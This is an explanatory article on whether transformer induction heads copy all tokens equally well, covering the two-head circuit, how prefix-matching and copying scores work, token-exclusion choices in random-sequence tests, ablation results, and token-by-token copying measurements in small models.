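# How evenly induction heads copy: random, rare and undertrained tokens, distractors and long contexts

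## How induction heads copy, and what "whatever A and B are" claims

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, predict text one piece at a time. Their attention heads carry information from earlier places in the text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A appeared earlier with B right after it, the induction head makes B a more likely prediction when A appears again.

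Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They worked out from the weights of a two-layer transformer how a pair of heads produces the copying. Less than three months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed such heads through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The heads form abruptly, early in training, and the models' predictions on repeated text improve at the same moment. One of their examples is the name "Dursleys", which recurs in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Once the heads have formed, the model predicts the ending "leys" far better because it can copy it from an earlier occurrence.

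Olsson and colleagues wrote that the copying rule "applies regardless of what A and B are". Read in its strongest form, this means that copying does not depend on which tokens are involved. But a model learns some tokens in its vocabulary far better than others, so the rule may hold for any A and B without working equally well for all of them. Seeing where it might work less well requires knowing how the model processes A and B.

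### Tokens, vectors and scores

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, before the text reaches a model. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, which had 65,536 entries in Olsson and colleagues' models. For every token, the model stores an embedding, the vector that represents the token as input, and an unembedding, the vector the model uses to score the token as a possible output. Some models use the same numbers for both, but Elhage and colleagues caution against treating the unembedding as simply undoing the embedding.

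Each position in the text has a vector, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Every attention layer and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions.

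An attention head does two separable jobs. First, its query-key (QK) weights determine how much attention each earlier position gets. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to, compares the query with each key, and uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to one. Second, its output-value (OV) weights transform the vectors at the positions with high attention weights, and the head adds the result to the vector at the current position.

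The model compares the final vector at the current position with the unembedding of every token. Each comparison gives a raw score, called a logit, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because layers only add to the stream, a token's logit in a model without MLP layers is, apart from a rescaling step, the sum of one term for the current token's embedding and one for each attention head. This makes it possible to measure how much a single head contributed to a single token's logit.

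### The circuit on a short sequence

A single attention head cannot work out that the text A B C A should continue with B. Olsson and colleagues explain that the head's score for a position depends on the token at that position and on the current token, whereas finding B requires a score that depends on the token *before* the position. Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy in a cruder way in one-layer models. These heads raise the probability of whatever token they attend to, but they attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next, according to statistics learned in training, so their copying depends on which tokens are involved.

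With two layers, an earlier head can supply the missing information. Let e(A) be the embedding of A and u(A) its unembedding. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the position just before and adds a copy of that position's content, transformed by a map P. B's position then carries e(B) + P e(A), and C's position carries e(C) + P e(B). The added term records which token came before.

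The induction head, in a later layer, now works at the final A. Its query comes from A and its keys come from the marks. With W for its matching weights, the scores are

score of B's position = e(A) · W P e(A)

score of C's position = e(A) · W P e(B)

The upper line compares A with itself, and the lower line compares A with B. If the weights give a token its highest score against itself, most of the attention goes to B's position. Elhage and colleagues describe this as computing the key from tokens shifted one place back. B itself barely affects the attention score. When there is no earlier A, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

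Say that B's position ends up with an attention weight a. The induction head then adds a × V e(B) to the stream, V being its copying weights, and the logit of B rises by

a × [u(B) · V e(B)]

This product is worth a second look. The weight a depends on A and on whatever else in the context competes for attention. The bracket depends on B alone. A memorised table of which token follows which would need an entry for each pair, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs. The circuit gets by with a matching strength for each A and a copying strength for each B, and so it can complete a pair that never occurred in training. Nothing in the algebra makes either strength the same for all tokens, however. (The equations leave out some smaller terms, along with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues also set aside.)

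Two experiments tested how closely real heads follow this scheme. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could blend the previous position's key into the current one, which supplies the mark without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement over long contexts that they otherwise lack. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described the other experiment in a comment that appeared with their paper. In two-layer models without MLPs, he replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the change in the model's error with the change from ablating the head (removing its contribution). Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, the literal rule (attend to exact earlier matches and to the first token) recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens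 in a row recovered another 10%. So even in about the smallest model that can have induction heads, roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect came from attention that these rules do not describe.

The wiring of induction heads is harder to read in larger models. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer the heads in models with MLP layers, so they define them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a later benchmark study, still treats the two-head circuit as the canonical one for this behaviour.

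### Five places where copying can fail

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) wanted to know why the induction circuit forms so suddenly in training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, they split it into five computations: two inside the previous-token head (attend, copy forward) and three inside the induction head (read from the right parts of the residual stream, match, copy out). Following one token through a full model needs a slightly different division, because copying can also fail before the first head acts or after the last one has finished.

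1. The input vector. Every later step works on e(A) and e(B). If training has hardly touched a token's embedding, or has left it almost identical to another token's, the heads have little to tell the token apart by.

2. The mark. The previous-token head has to attend to the right place, and P has to preserve enough of A for later recognition. In the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, this head attended mainly to the previous token but also, more weakly, to the present one and to the one two places back, so the mark is somewhat blurred. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, seems to have a second method as well. There an earlier head attends from the later A to the first A and fetches its position, and the induction head attends one place further on. The mark then sits on the later A and consists of a position.

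3. The match. Attention is a contest, so A's score against itself matters only relative to the scores of the other positions. With a lead of 5 over each of 100 rivals, the right position gets about 60% of the attention; with the same lead over 1,000 rivals it gets about 13%. Either a weak score for A or a crowd of rivals can spoil the match.

4. The copy. V has to turn e(B) into something that favours B over other tokens. Elhage and colleagues test for this with a summary of the whole weight matrix (whether its eigenvalues are positive), and they warn that a matrix can pass and still lower the logit of some tokens when it attends to them. In their phrase, it is "copying on average".

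5. The final scoring. The model compares the finished vector with u(B) and with every other token's unembedding, and other heads, MLP layers and the current token's own embedding have all added to that vector. B can get a healthy push from the induction head and still lose. It can also win without one, where the surrounding text makes B the obvious continuation.

Copying can fail at points 1, 2 and 3 for A, the token that has to be recognised, and at points 1, 4 and 5 for B, the token that has to be output. In a long repeated passage, each token is first the B of one pair and then the A of the next, so a test that reports only whether the model predicted the next token correctly mixes the two kinds of failure. Points 4 and 5 are also hard to separate from the model's output alone, because the rise in B's logit depends on both V and u(B). A small rise could mean that the head wrote the wrong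 thing or that the output layer has a poor vector for reading it.

Matching and copying seem to be separate problems for a model to learn. Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on short sequences that pair images of written characters with labels, then show one of the characters again, and the model must supply its label. They held parts of the circuit fixed in their finished state throughout training so they could watch the remaining parts develop alone. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the learning of the match, while adding more labels slowed only the learning of the copy. They suggest that a larger vocabulary may therefore make copying harder for language models to learn, though they did not test that in a language model.

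A token that one head copies badly may still come out right, because other heads can make up for the failure. In the same experiments, three previous-token heads fed several induction heads, with a good deal of overlap. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker ones together compensated for the loss.

### What Olsson and colleagues claimed

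Olsson and colleagues use the phrase "regardless of what A and B are" in arguing that induction heads implement a simple algorithm rather than rely on a memorised table of statistics about which tokens follow which. Such a table would be useless for pairs that did not appear in training. The phrase means that the rule doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. It isn't a measure of how often the rule succeeds.

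Olsson and colleagues also hedged the sentence in a footnote, writing that the heads seem to "largely decouple" A and B, and that some may specialise in certain kinds of As or Bs. A specialised head would copy some tokens better than others, so the footnote allows for unevenness within single heads. It leaves open whether a model's heads together cover the vocabulary evenly.

Another footnote, attached to their definition, says that real heads do not show the defining properties perfectly but fall on a continuum, with a clear subset far above chance. In their 13-billion-parameter model, the head they chose to illustrate literal copying scored 0.89 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.75 for attending to the right place. A head that helps with translation scored 0.20 and 0.85, and one that matches abstract patterns scored 0.69 and 0.94. All three count as induction heads. The translation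 head finds the right place more reliably than the literal copier does but raises the token it finds there much less, as one would expect if points 3 and 4 can vary independently.

The main text also includes a condition. The heads can work "in some sense" outside their training data, as long as the local statistics early in a context are representative of those that come later. When they are not, following the rule can make predictions worse. In the *Harry Potter* passage, "Mrs" comes twice before "Dursley" and then before "Potter", and the models get worse at predicting "Potter" once induction heads form. The circuit has still followed the rule, so such cases are not failures to copy.

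### Three readings of the claim

The claim that induction heads copy whatever A and B are could mean at least three things, and an experiment that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

Under the uniform-success reading, copying works equally well for every token. A reliable gap between tokens counts against this reading if the comparison holds the distance, the number of rivals and the surrounding text constant. Uniform success of the head is a separate claim from uniform success of the model, because a head could copy every token equally well while the model's final scoring favoured common tokens and made its answers uneven. The claim about the model is easier to test.

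Under the "same operation" reading, the claim is only that one computation serves every token. All tokens pass through the same P, W and V, but their vectors differ, so their results may differ too. A gap in success is therefore not evidence against this reading by itself, but evidence that different tokens use different machinery would be. For example, ablating one group of heads might abolish the copying of names and leave the copying of numbers intact, while ablating another group had the opposite effect. Success on a pair might also depend on the pair in a way that A's matching strength and B's copying strength could not predict, which would suggest stored associations. Specialised heads are harder to classify. If ten heads each handle their own share of the vocabulary by the same steps, the model has ten copies of one kind of operation, and a defender of the reading has to say whether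 that is enough.

The open-ended reading is that copying extends to tokens the model was never trained on. A failure on an untrained token, one that never occurred in the training text, such as a reserved slot in the vocabulary, would be evidence against this reading. Results on rare tokens, which occurred seldom but often enough for the model to learn their vectors, cannot settle the matter, and neither can results on undertrained tokens, which were almost absent from the text. It also matters where the failure occurs. If an untrained token fails at the match or the copy, the heads' operation does not extend to that token. If it fails only in the final scoring, the heads may have worked, and the dispute is then about whether the claim concerns the heads or the whole model.

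One of the readings can be true while another is false. A large enough lookup table could copy every familiar token equally well without applying a single operation to all of them. A single operation applied to the whole vocabulary could still work better for some tokens than for others, and fail on untrained vectors.

A new combination of tokens can also be mistaken for a new token. Singh and colleagues tested their trained model on 100 kinds of character that it had never processed, and it still matched them. But a previously trained vision network had encoded the images, so even an unfamiliar character arrived with a usable vector, and the experiment did not test point 1. To test copying, they held back 20% of the label pairs. The model handled those too, but each label had occurred in training as part of another pair. Random sequences of ordinary tokens have the same limitation because,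 although nearly every pair is new, every token is already in the model's vocabulary and usually has a trained vector.

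## Repeated random tokens: the test that defines an induction head

Most of the evidence that induction heads can copy arbitrary tokens comes from one test. A researcher draws a random sequence of tokens, repeats it so that a single input contains two or more copies in a row, and measures what the attention heads do during the later copies. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on such an input, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises the attended token's logit.

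Random tokens are useful because they rule out other ways of getting the answer. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model might predict "sat" by copying, or because "cat sat" was common in its training text. The cruder heads found in one-layer models, which attend to whatever could plausibly come next, might also do well on such a sentence, so Olsson and colleagues chose random sequences to exclude them. Learned phrases don't help with a random sequence, so on the first copy a model with 65,536 tokens to choose from can do no better than give each about the same probability. Its loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) is then about 11.1. On the second copy the loss can fall almost to zero, but only if the model uses the first copy.

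However, these sequences are unlike ordinary text. A head may copy random tokens well because nothing else it has learned applies to them, but do something more complex on real sentences, as the translation head described earlier does.

### How the two scores work

The prefix-matching score measures the matching step. For a sequence of N tokens shown twice, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it as

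score = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The current token first occurred at position i − N, so i − N + 1 is the position just after it. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens in four copies and averaged over ten such sequences. With four copies, a token can have up to three earlier occurrences, and a perfect head scores 1 only if the calculation sums the attention to all of them.

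Suppose the sequence is P Q R S T P Q R S T. The positions of P, Q, R and S in the second copy count towards the score. One head gives the correct earlier position 0.72, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72 of its attention. Another gives it 0.95, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.04. Both score 0.72, although the second head fails almost completely on S. In a longer sequence, with 1,000 tokens, a head could give the correct position no attention for 20 of them and still score 0.97 if it gave 0.99 for the rest.

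The copying score measures the copying step. Olsson and colleagues took a head's output on 25 random tokens and used the unembeddings to calculate how much it changed each logit. They subtracted the average change, set negative values to zero, and compared the rise for the attended token with the rise for all the tokens in the sample. The resulting ratio runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended token's. They then rescaled the ratio to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a ratio of 0.45 becomes a score of 0.8.

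This score is also an average, and it compares the attended token only with the other tokens in the sample. If a head raised a near-synonym outside the sample even more than the token itself, the score would barely reflect it. This is plausible, because Adam Scherlis noted that the copying weights of the induction heads he studied partly confuse tokens with similar meanings. The score also measures only the head's direct effect on the output, so it leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's contribution.

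In small models without MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues compared both scores with quantities computed from the weights and found good agreement. But those quantities are summaries too, so the comparison would not have revealed a few tokens that the heads match badly. The quantity for prefix matching is the trace of a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each diagonal entry is one token's match with itself, the e(A) · W P e(A) of the previous section, summed over the available previous-token heads. The trace adds up these entries, so it can be large even when some of them are zero or negative.

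Later studies often leave out the copying score. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that prefix matching is enough to identify the heads, because heads of little relevance can also copy well. This seems reasonable if the aim is to find induction heads, but the resulting scores measure only how well a head matches A, the token it has to match, so they can't show how strongly it copies different Bs.

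### Which tokens count as random

Olsson and colleagues write of "completely random tokens" in their main text, but in their appendix they say that they excluded the most common and least common tokens, without giving a cut-off. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of a 66-billion-parameter model, kept the exclusion to remove the effects of memorised training text. Crosbie and Shutova excluded the most common 4% and the least common 4% of tokens, and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) used the same figure two years later. That study also computed separate scores for text tokens, speech tokens and mixtures of the two, which at least shows whether a head favours one kind.

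Other researchers restrict the tokens differently. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) shuffled the tokens of documents from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, specifically to keep out undertrained tokens. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added random snippets to a model's training text, drawing them from the middle 90% of token IDs to avoid special and rare tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) describe their tokens only as random.

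| Source | Tokens in the sequence | Tokens missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 random tokens | most and least common, no cut-off given |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 random tokens | most common 4%, least common 4% |
| *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* | 50 random tokens, all different | most common 4%, least common 4% |
| *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* | 1,000 "commonly used tokens" | everything uncommon |
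| Feucht and colleagues | shuffled tokens of real documents | rare and undertrained |
| Sabry and Belz (training snippets) | 20 tokens from the middle 90% of token numbers | special and rare |

Shuffling real text also affects common tokens, because a shuffled document contains tokens in proportion to how often people use them, whereas a uniform draw gives every eligible token the same chance. A comma may occur several times in one sequence, each time followed by a different token, in which case the correct match is no longer unique. Common tokens also count for much more in the average than they would under a uniform draw.

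These choices made sense because the researchers wanted to find heads that copy, and a token with a barely trained vector could lower every head's score for reasons that have little to do with the head. But copying "regardless of what A and B are" is most in doubt for these tokens. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Crosbie and Shutova studied, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so their rule excludes roughly 10,000. A high score on the rest is evidence about the well-trained middle of the vocabulary. It doesn't test the open-ended reading, on which copying extends to untrained tokens, and it tests the uniform-success reading only where success is most likely.

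Even without exclusions, the usual samples would be too small to find isolated failures. Ten sequences of 25 tokens make 250 draws, which is less than 0.4% of the number of entries in Olsson and colleagues' vocabulary. If one eligible token in a thousand failed completely, 250 draws would miss every failure about 78% of the time. Crosbie and Shutova also drew 250 tokens, in five sequences of 50. Sabry and Belz scored heads on 50,000 sequences of 500 tokens. Those 25 million draws must have included nearly every eligible token many times, but the published scores are averages for each head, with no breakdown by token.

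### From a high score to a head that matters

A high score doesn't show which rule a head follows. In Scherlis's replication, attention to exact matches on one token recovered only about 65% of the induction head's effect, and matches on two tokens in a row recovered part of the rest. For example, recovery would be 65% if removing a head raised the loss by 0.20 and idealising its attention raised it by 0.07. The random-token test cannot separate the two kinds of match when every token in the sequence is different, because the last occurrence of a token is then also the last occurrence of the pair ending in it. A head that needs two matching tokens could therefore score close to 1 and still fail on ordinary text whenever only one token matches.

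A high score also doesn't establish that a model depends on the head. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) measured eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. The margins of error are tiny (0.977 to 0.979 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model), but they measure uncertainty about the average, not the spread between tokens.

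Saldaña Ulloa then removed the best head from each model and compared the damage on a copying task with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. The difference was significant in only three of the eight models, all with a p-value of 0.04, the smallest possible with 24 comparisons. In the GPT-2 model whose best head scored 0.935, removing that head did no measurable harm. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the best head did considerable damage, but removing random heads also did enough damage that the result did not stand out. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did more damage than removing the best head. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the head did more damage than removing the MLP layer.

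These results are mixed and come from one set of small models. The weak ones may be because Saldaña Ulloa removed only a single head and other induction heads made up for its loss, as they did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. If so, the model can copy more evenly than any single head does, and a high or low score for one head is a poor guide to the model's accuracy.

Sabry and Belz argue more generally that a head can have an induction "signature", meaning a high score, without being "load-bearing", meaning that the model needs it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text alone and others also on short random sequences to copy, mostly early in training. At the two smaller sizes, adding the random sequences produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. It did not reliably improve how well the models learned tasks from examples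 in the context, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of 19 simple tasks.

They then disabled the highest-scoring 2% of heads in every layer. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text lost 19.5% of its score on the simple tasks, compared with 14.5% for the model with extra practice in forward copying. Disabling random heads lowered their scores by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. The strongest heads at this size scored below 0.5, whereas those in the smaller models scored close to 1, so heads with middling scores can matter a lot. The figures for the smallest model are harder to trust because disabling random heads improved the ordinary model's result by 17.0%, which suggests that the results are very noisy. The tasks also involved more than copying, so the experiment shows that a head's score doesn't measure how far a model relies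 on its induction heads, but it gives no reason to think that the heads copy badly.

In larger models the prefix-matching score can be a better guide. Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples and asked it whether a string of four letters repeated a pair, as X H X H does. It was right 91.3% of the time. When they removed the 1% of heads with the highest scores, accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing random heads lowered it only to 85.9%. When they kept the high-scoring heads and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones, accuracy was 65.3%, so most of the drop came from losing the kind of attention that the score measures. Crosbie and Shutova still call the score a proxy and say that confirming a true induction head requires checking its mechanism.

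Feucht and colleagues measured copying more directly. They ran a model on a repeated random sequence, took one head's output at the point where copying was due, and inserted it into a second run whose first half contained other tokens. Any rise in the probability of the correct token was due to that head's output. In Llama-2-7B, this causal score had a correlation of 0.63 with an attention-based score, so attention accounted for about 40% of the variation in causal scores between heads. But the causal score is an average over random sequences, so a head could score well even if it failed to copy a few tokens.

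### Accuracy per token and per sequence

Some experiments measure the whole model's accuracy instead of scoring its heads. They may count the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly or the share of sequences that it copies without any mistake, and the two figures can give very different impressions. If each token comes out right with probability p, independently of the others, a sequence of n tokens comes out perfect with probability pⁿ. For 500 tokens:

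| Accuracy per token | Perfect copies of 500 tokens |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.998% | 99% |

A model that copies each token correctly 99% of the time will therefore almost never copy 500 tokens perfectly. Whole-sequence accuracy is a much stricter measure, so a low value need not mean that copying has broken down. A per-token accuracy of 99.998%, meanwhile, means one error in 50,000 tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a single token that always fails would be enough to produce that error rate.

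Neither figure shows whether failures are spread evenly across tokens. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of failing on any token, while another always fails on 0.1% of the vocabulary and never fails on the rest. On fresh sequences drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, both have 99.9% accuracy per token and copy 500 tokens perfectly 61% of the time, but only the first fits the uniform-success reading. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test the same tokens repeatedly in different sequences and count the failures for each token.

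## Copying strength token by token in small models

In March 2023 a researcher came close to running such a test, taking 10,000 tokens one at a time through a small transformer. The motive was a suspicion that the usual account of the circuit, the one Elhage and colleagues gave, is incomplete. If induction works whatever A and B are, the heads must be able to carry any token in the vocabulary, and they look too narrow for that. (A member of the team behind the usual account later wrote that a software bug had led them to misunderstand the induction heads in their own two-layer models.)

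### How much fits through a narrow head

The model had two attention layers, no MLP layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Eight heads in each layer share those dimensions, so each head has only 32 numbers to pass on what it reads. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. In both models, the output has to single out one token among tens of thousands. The residual stream at B's position also has to fit B itself, information about A and whatever other heads need to read there.

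A head with few dimensions can still, in principle, copy many different tokens. Counting only whether each number is positive or negative, 32 numbers can form 2³², or about 4.3 billion, patterns. But the output layer must also be able to distinguish these patterns, which it does by comparing their directions. Suppose that 50,000 tokens have vectors of length 1 pointing in random directions in 32 dimensions. A token's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with the most similar other token is typically about 0.65. A head that wrote B's vector multiplied by 20 would therefore add 20 to B's logit and about 13 to that of its closest rival, making B about 1,100 times likelier relative to that rival. In 64 dimensions, the dot product with the most similar other token falls to about 0.5.

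So a narrow head can pick out any token in a large vocabulary, but it also substantially raises the scores of similar tokens. Real token vectors aren't random, and some have many more close neighbors than others. This is a reason to expect copying to vary between tokens even when every head works as intended.

The researcher proposed two ways a model might cope with the lack of room. One is to keep B and a compressed copy of A in separate parts of the residual stream at B's position. The induction head then matches on A's part and passes on B's part. Compressing A roughly would do little harm, because A only has to be distinguished from the other tokens in the context, whereas B has to be distinguished from the whole vocabulary. If so, copying strength should vary more with the token in the B role than with the token in the A role.

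The other possibility is subtraction. The previous-token head writes −A to B's position, which then holds B − A. The induction head copies this difference to the final position, where the stream already contains A, so the sum is B. A cancels only if both heads copy it accurately, so copying A poorly does about as much damage as copying B poorly.

### Measuring the change in odds

Each test sequence consisted of ten random tokens, then A and B, then ten more random tokens, then A again. For comparison, the researcher shuffled everything before the final A. B was still somewhere in the shuffled context but almost never directly after A. If p is the probability that the model gives to B after the intact context and q the probability after the shuffled one, then

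induction strength = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

A rise from 0.001 to 0.2 gives −1.39 − (−6.91), or about 5.5.

Log-odds work better here than plain probabilities because B's log-odds rise by exactly as much as its logit when no other logit changes. The measure is therefore close to what the induction heads add to B's logit. Comparing with a shuffled context also removes the effect of heads that favour any token already in the context, since B appears in both contexts.

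A token can have high induction strength and still not be the model's top prediction. If its probability starts at 0.00002 and it gains 5.5, it ends up at about 0.005, and the model will probably predict something else. The shuffled context also isn't completely neutral, because a different token now follows the first A and the induction heads raise that token's probability. If that token takes 20% of the probability, B's odds in the shuffled context fall by about a fifth, and its measured strength rises by about 0.2 even though the model is no better at copying it.

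The researcher averaged each token's strength over 256 sequences in which it was A and another 256 in which it was B, with a random partner token each time. If a pair's strength is A's attention weight times B's copying strength, averaging over many partners should isolate the tested token's contribution. Averaging also hides effects specific to certain pairs, so these results cannot show whether the model stored some pairs as associations.

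### Wide variation, but few outright failures

Copying strength differed greatly from token to token. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because averaging over 256 sequences shrinks random variation by a factor of 16. This model therefore does not copy all tokens equally well when success is measured by how far the repeated pair raises B's odds.

Copying strength was nevertheless quite high for almost all the tokens, so the model did not solve the capacity problem by copying a small part of its vocabulary well and ignoring the rest.

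The sample may overstate how well the model copies, because it consisted of the first 10,000 entries in the vocabulary. Common tokenisers number their entries roughly from frequent to rare, so the least common tokens were probably missing. How often a token occurred in training might explain the variation, but the researcher did not test this.

A further experiment measured how much the repeated pair raises the log-odds of tokens other than B. The researcher ranked tokens by how similar their unembeddings are to B's and calculated the same log-odds change for them over 4,096 sequences. With the change for random tokens set as zero, the tokens similar to B gained roughly half as much as B did. This agrees with Adam Scherlis's earlier observation that other small models confuse similar tokens.

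Such a leak need not cause errors. If B gains 6 and a neighbour gains 3, B's odds go up about 400-fold and the neighbour's about 20-fold, so B becomes about 20 times more likely relative to the neighbour than it was before. The model would still predict the neighbour if it had been more than 20 times as likely as B to begin with. This might happen when B is an unusual spelling of a common word, even if the heads copied B as strongly as any other token.

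### What the results say about compression

The spread of strengths was similar in the two roles. Under the separate-subspaces hypothesis it should have been wider for B, so the researcher counted the result against the hypothesis. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the softmax can turn small differences in matching into large differences in attention. With 20 competing positions, the right position gets 27% of the attention if its matching score is 2 higher than theirs, and 73% if it is 4 higher. Tokens in the A role could therefore vary a lot in strength even if the model could compress A heavily without much harm.

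Subtraction fits the similar spreads better, but the experiment did not test directly for cancellation, for instance by checking whether attention to B's position lowers the logit of A. We would also expect a similar spread in both roles if some tokens had better vectors than others, without any subtraction.

The researcher thought that neither hypothesis explained the leak to neighbouring tokens. Copying strength dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbour but only slightly from there to the fifteenth, as if B's presence in the context had a special effect. Geometry alone might produce this pattern, because similarity falls in a similar way. Among the 50,000 random directions described above, a token's similarity is 1 to itself, about 0.65 to its nearest neighbour and about 0.57 to its fifteenth-nearest. Plotting strength against similarity instead of rank would show whether geometry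 accounts for the whole pattern.

### Heads that copy some labels worse than others

All these measurements come from the model's output, so they can't show which head was responsible for a weak token, or whether the problem was in matching or copying. Singh and colleagues separated matching from copying in an even smaller model. Its residual stream had 64 dimensions and each layer had eight heads, which normally leaves eight dimensions per head.

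In the character-labelling task described earlier, their model had only five labels to copy. The heads had eight dimensions, enough to represent the labels as vectors at right angles to one another. The labels were also about equally common in training, though holding back two of the ten possible pairs made them slightly unequal. If the heads copied the labels unevenly, neither lack of space nor rarity would be a very convincing explanation.

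Singh and colleagues switched off every head in the second layer except one and measured how often the model gave the right label. Then they repeated the test with the remaining head's attention fixed entirely on the correct label. This makes the matching step perfect, so any remaining error must come from copying or final scoring.

| Head left on | Accuracy | Accuracy with perfect attention | Accuracy on the 58 sequences that head 3 still got wrong |
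|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 76.5% | 82.8% | 86.2% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 82.7% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 65.4% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 58.9% | 70.7% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 22.4% |
| 0 | 40.3% | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 28.5% | 0% |

Most of the heads clearly copy imperfectly. Head 1 gets about one label in six wrong even when it attends only to the correct label. But these heads developed as parts of a group, so a head that normally makes a modest contribution to a sum may fail alone because that contribution is too small, not because it favors the wrong label.

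The errors also depended on the label. Head 3 made relatively more of its mistakes on labels 1 and 3, while heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. But head 3 failed on only 58 of 78,400 sequences, so even if all the failures involved labels 1 and 3, its error rate on them would be about 0.2%.

Other heads in the first layer also contributed to the copying. When Singh and colleagues removed the five that were not previous-token heads and held the second layer's attention fixed, accuracy fell to 34%. When they removed the three previous-token heads in the same way, accuracy stayed at 99.85%. In this model, the induction heads relied on other heads to prepare the label before copying it. A token could therefore copy badly because that preparation failed, a possibility the simple two-head circuit leaves out.

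### Why a circuit can be more even than its heads

With all its heads working, the model reached 99.99% accuracy, or roughly 8 errors in 78,400 sequences. It could do better than its best head because the heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. Suppose one head puts label 0 ahead of its rivals by 6 logits when 0 is correct, but leaves label 1 behind by 1 when 1 is correct. A second head puts label 0 ahead by 1 and label 1 ahead by 5. Together they put label 0 ahead by 7 and label 1 ahead by 4, so the model gets both right, although the first head alone would always miss label 1.

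Adding several heads together can reduce the unevenness even if they don't compensate for one another. If four equally strong heads vary independently across tokens, the relative spread of their sum is half that of a single head. If one head tends to be strong where another is weak, the sum is more even still. Weaknesses that all the heads share do not average out, however many heads there are. A poorly learned embedding would be one example, since every head uses it.

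Training could also lead later heads to compensate for earlier ones. Once head 3 had formed, most of the remaining error lay in the sequences it got wrong, so later heads could reduce the error most by handling those. Heads 1 and 5 formed after head 3 and were good at the labels on which it did worst. Singh and colleagues call this the "residual heads" hypothesis, and they found evidence for and against it.

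The evidence in the last column of the table is mixed. On the 58 sequences where head 3 failed to copy correctly, head 1 did slightly better than usual, as the hypothesis predicts, but every other head did worse than usual. Head 5 copied correctly on only half of them, even though it makes almost no mistakes on labels 1 and 3. Either many of the 58 sequences involved other labels, or the failures depended on more than the label.

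Without the correction to attention, head 3 alone failed on 1,553 sequences. All seven other heads did worse on those sequences than on the full set (head 1, for example, fell from 76.5% to 64.8%), so some sequences were apparently harder for every head. The label-by-label comparison comes from one trained network, and another training run might divide the labels among the heads differently. The heads do compensate for one another, in that their sum succeeds where a single head fails, but it remains a conjecture that they specialise in one another's mistakes.

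These results are consistent with the "same operation" reading, because all eight heads attend to a label and raise its logit, though some do it better than others.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

Both studies predate 2025, and both models are tiny by current standards. Researchers mostly call heads in larger models "induction heads" because of their behaviour, and according to *some common confusion about induction heads*, many readers wrongly believe that the mechanism in those models is also understood. A result about compression in a two-layer model may therefore not apply to larger ones.

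As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of a larger model, with thousands of tokens tested one by one in both roles. The closest studies report results by head or by type of word.

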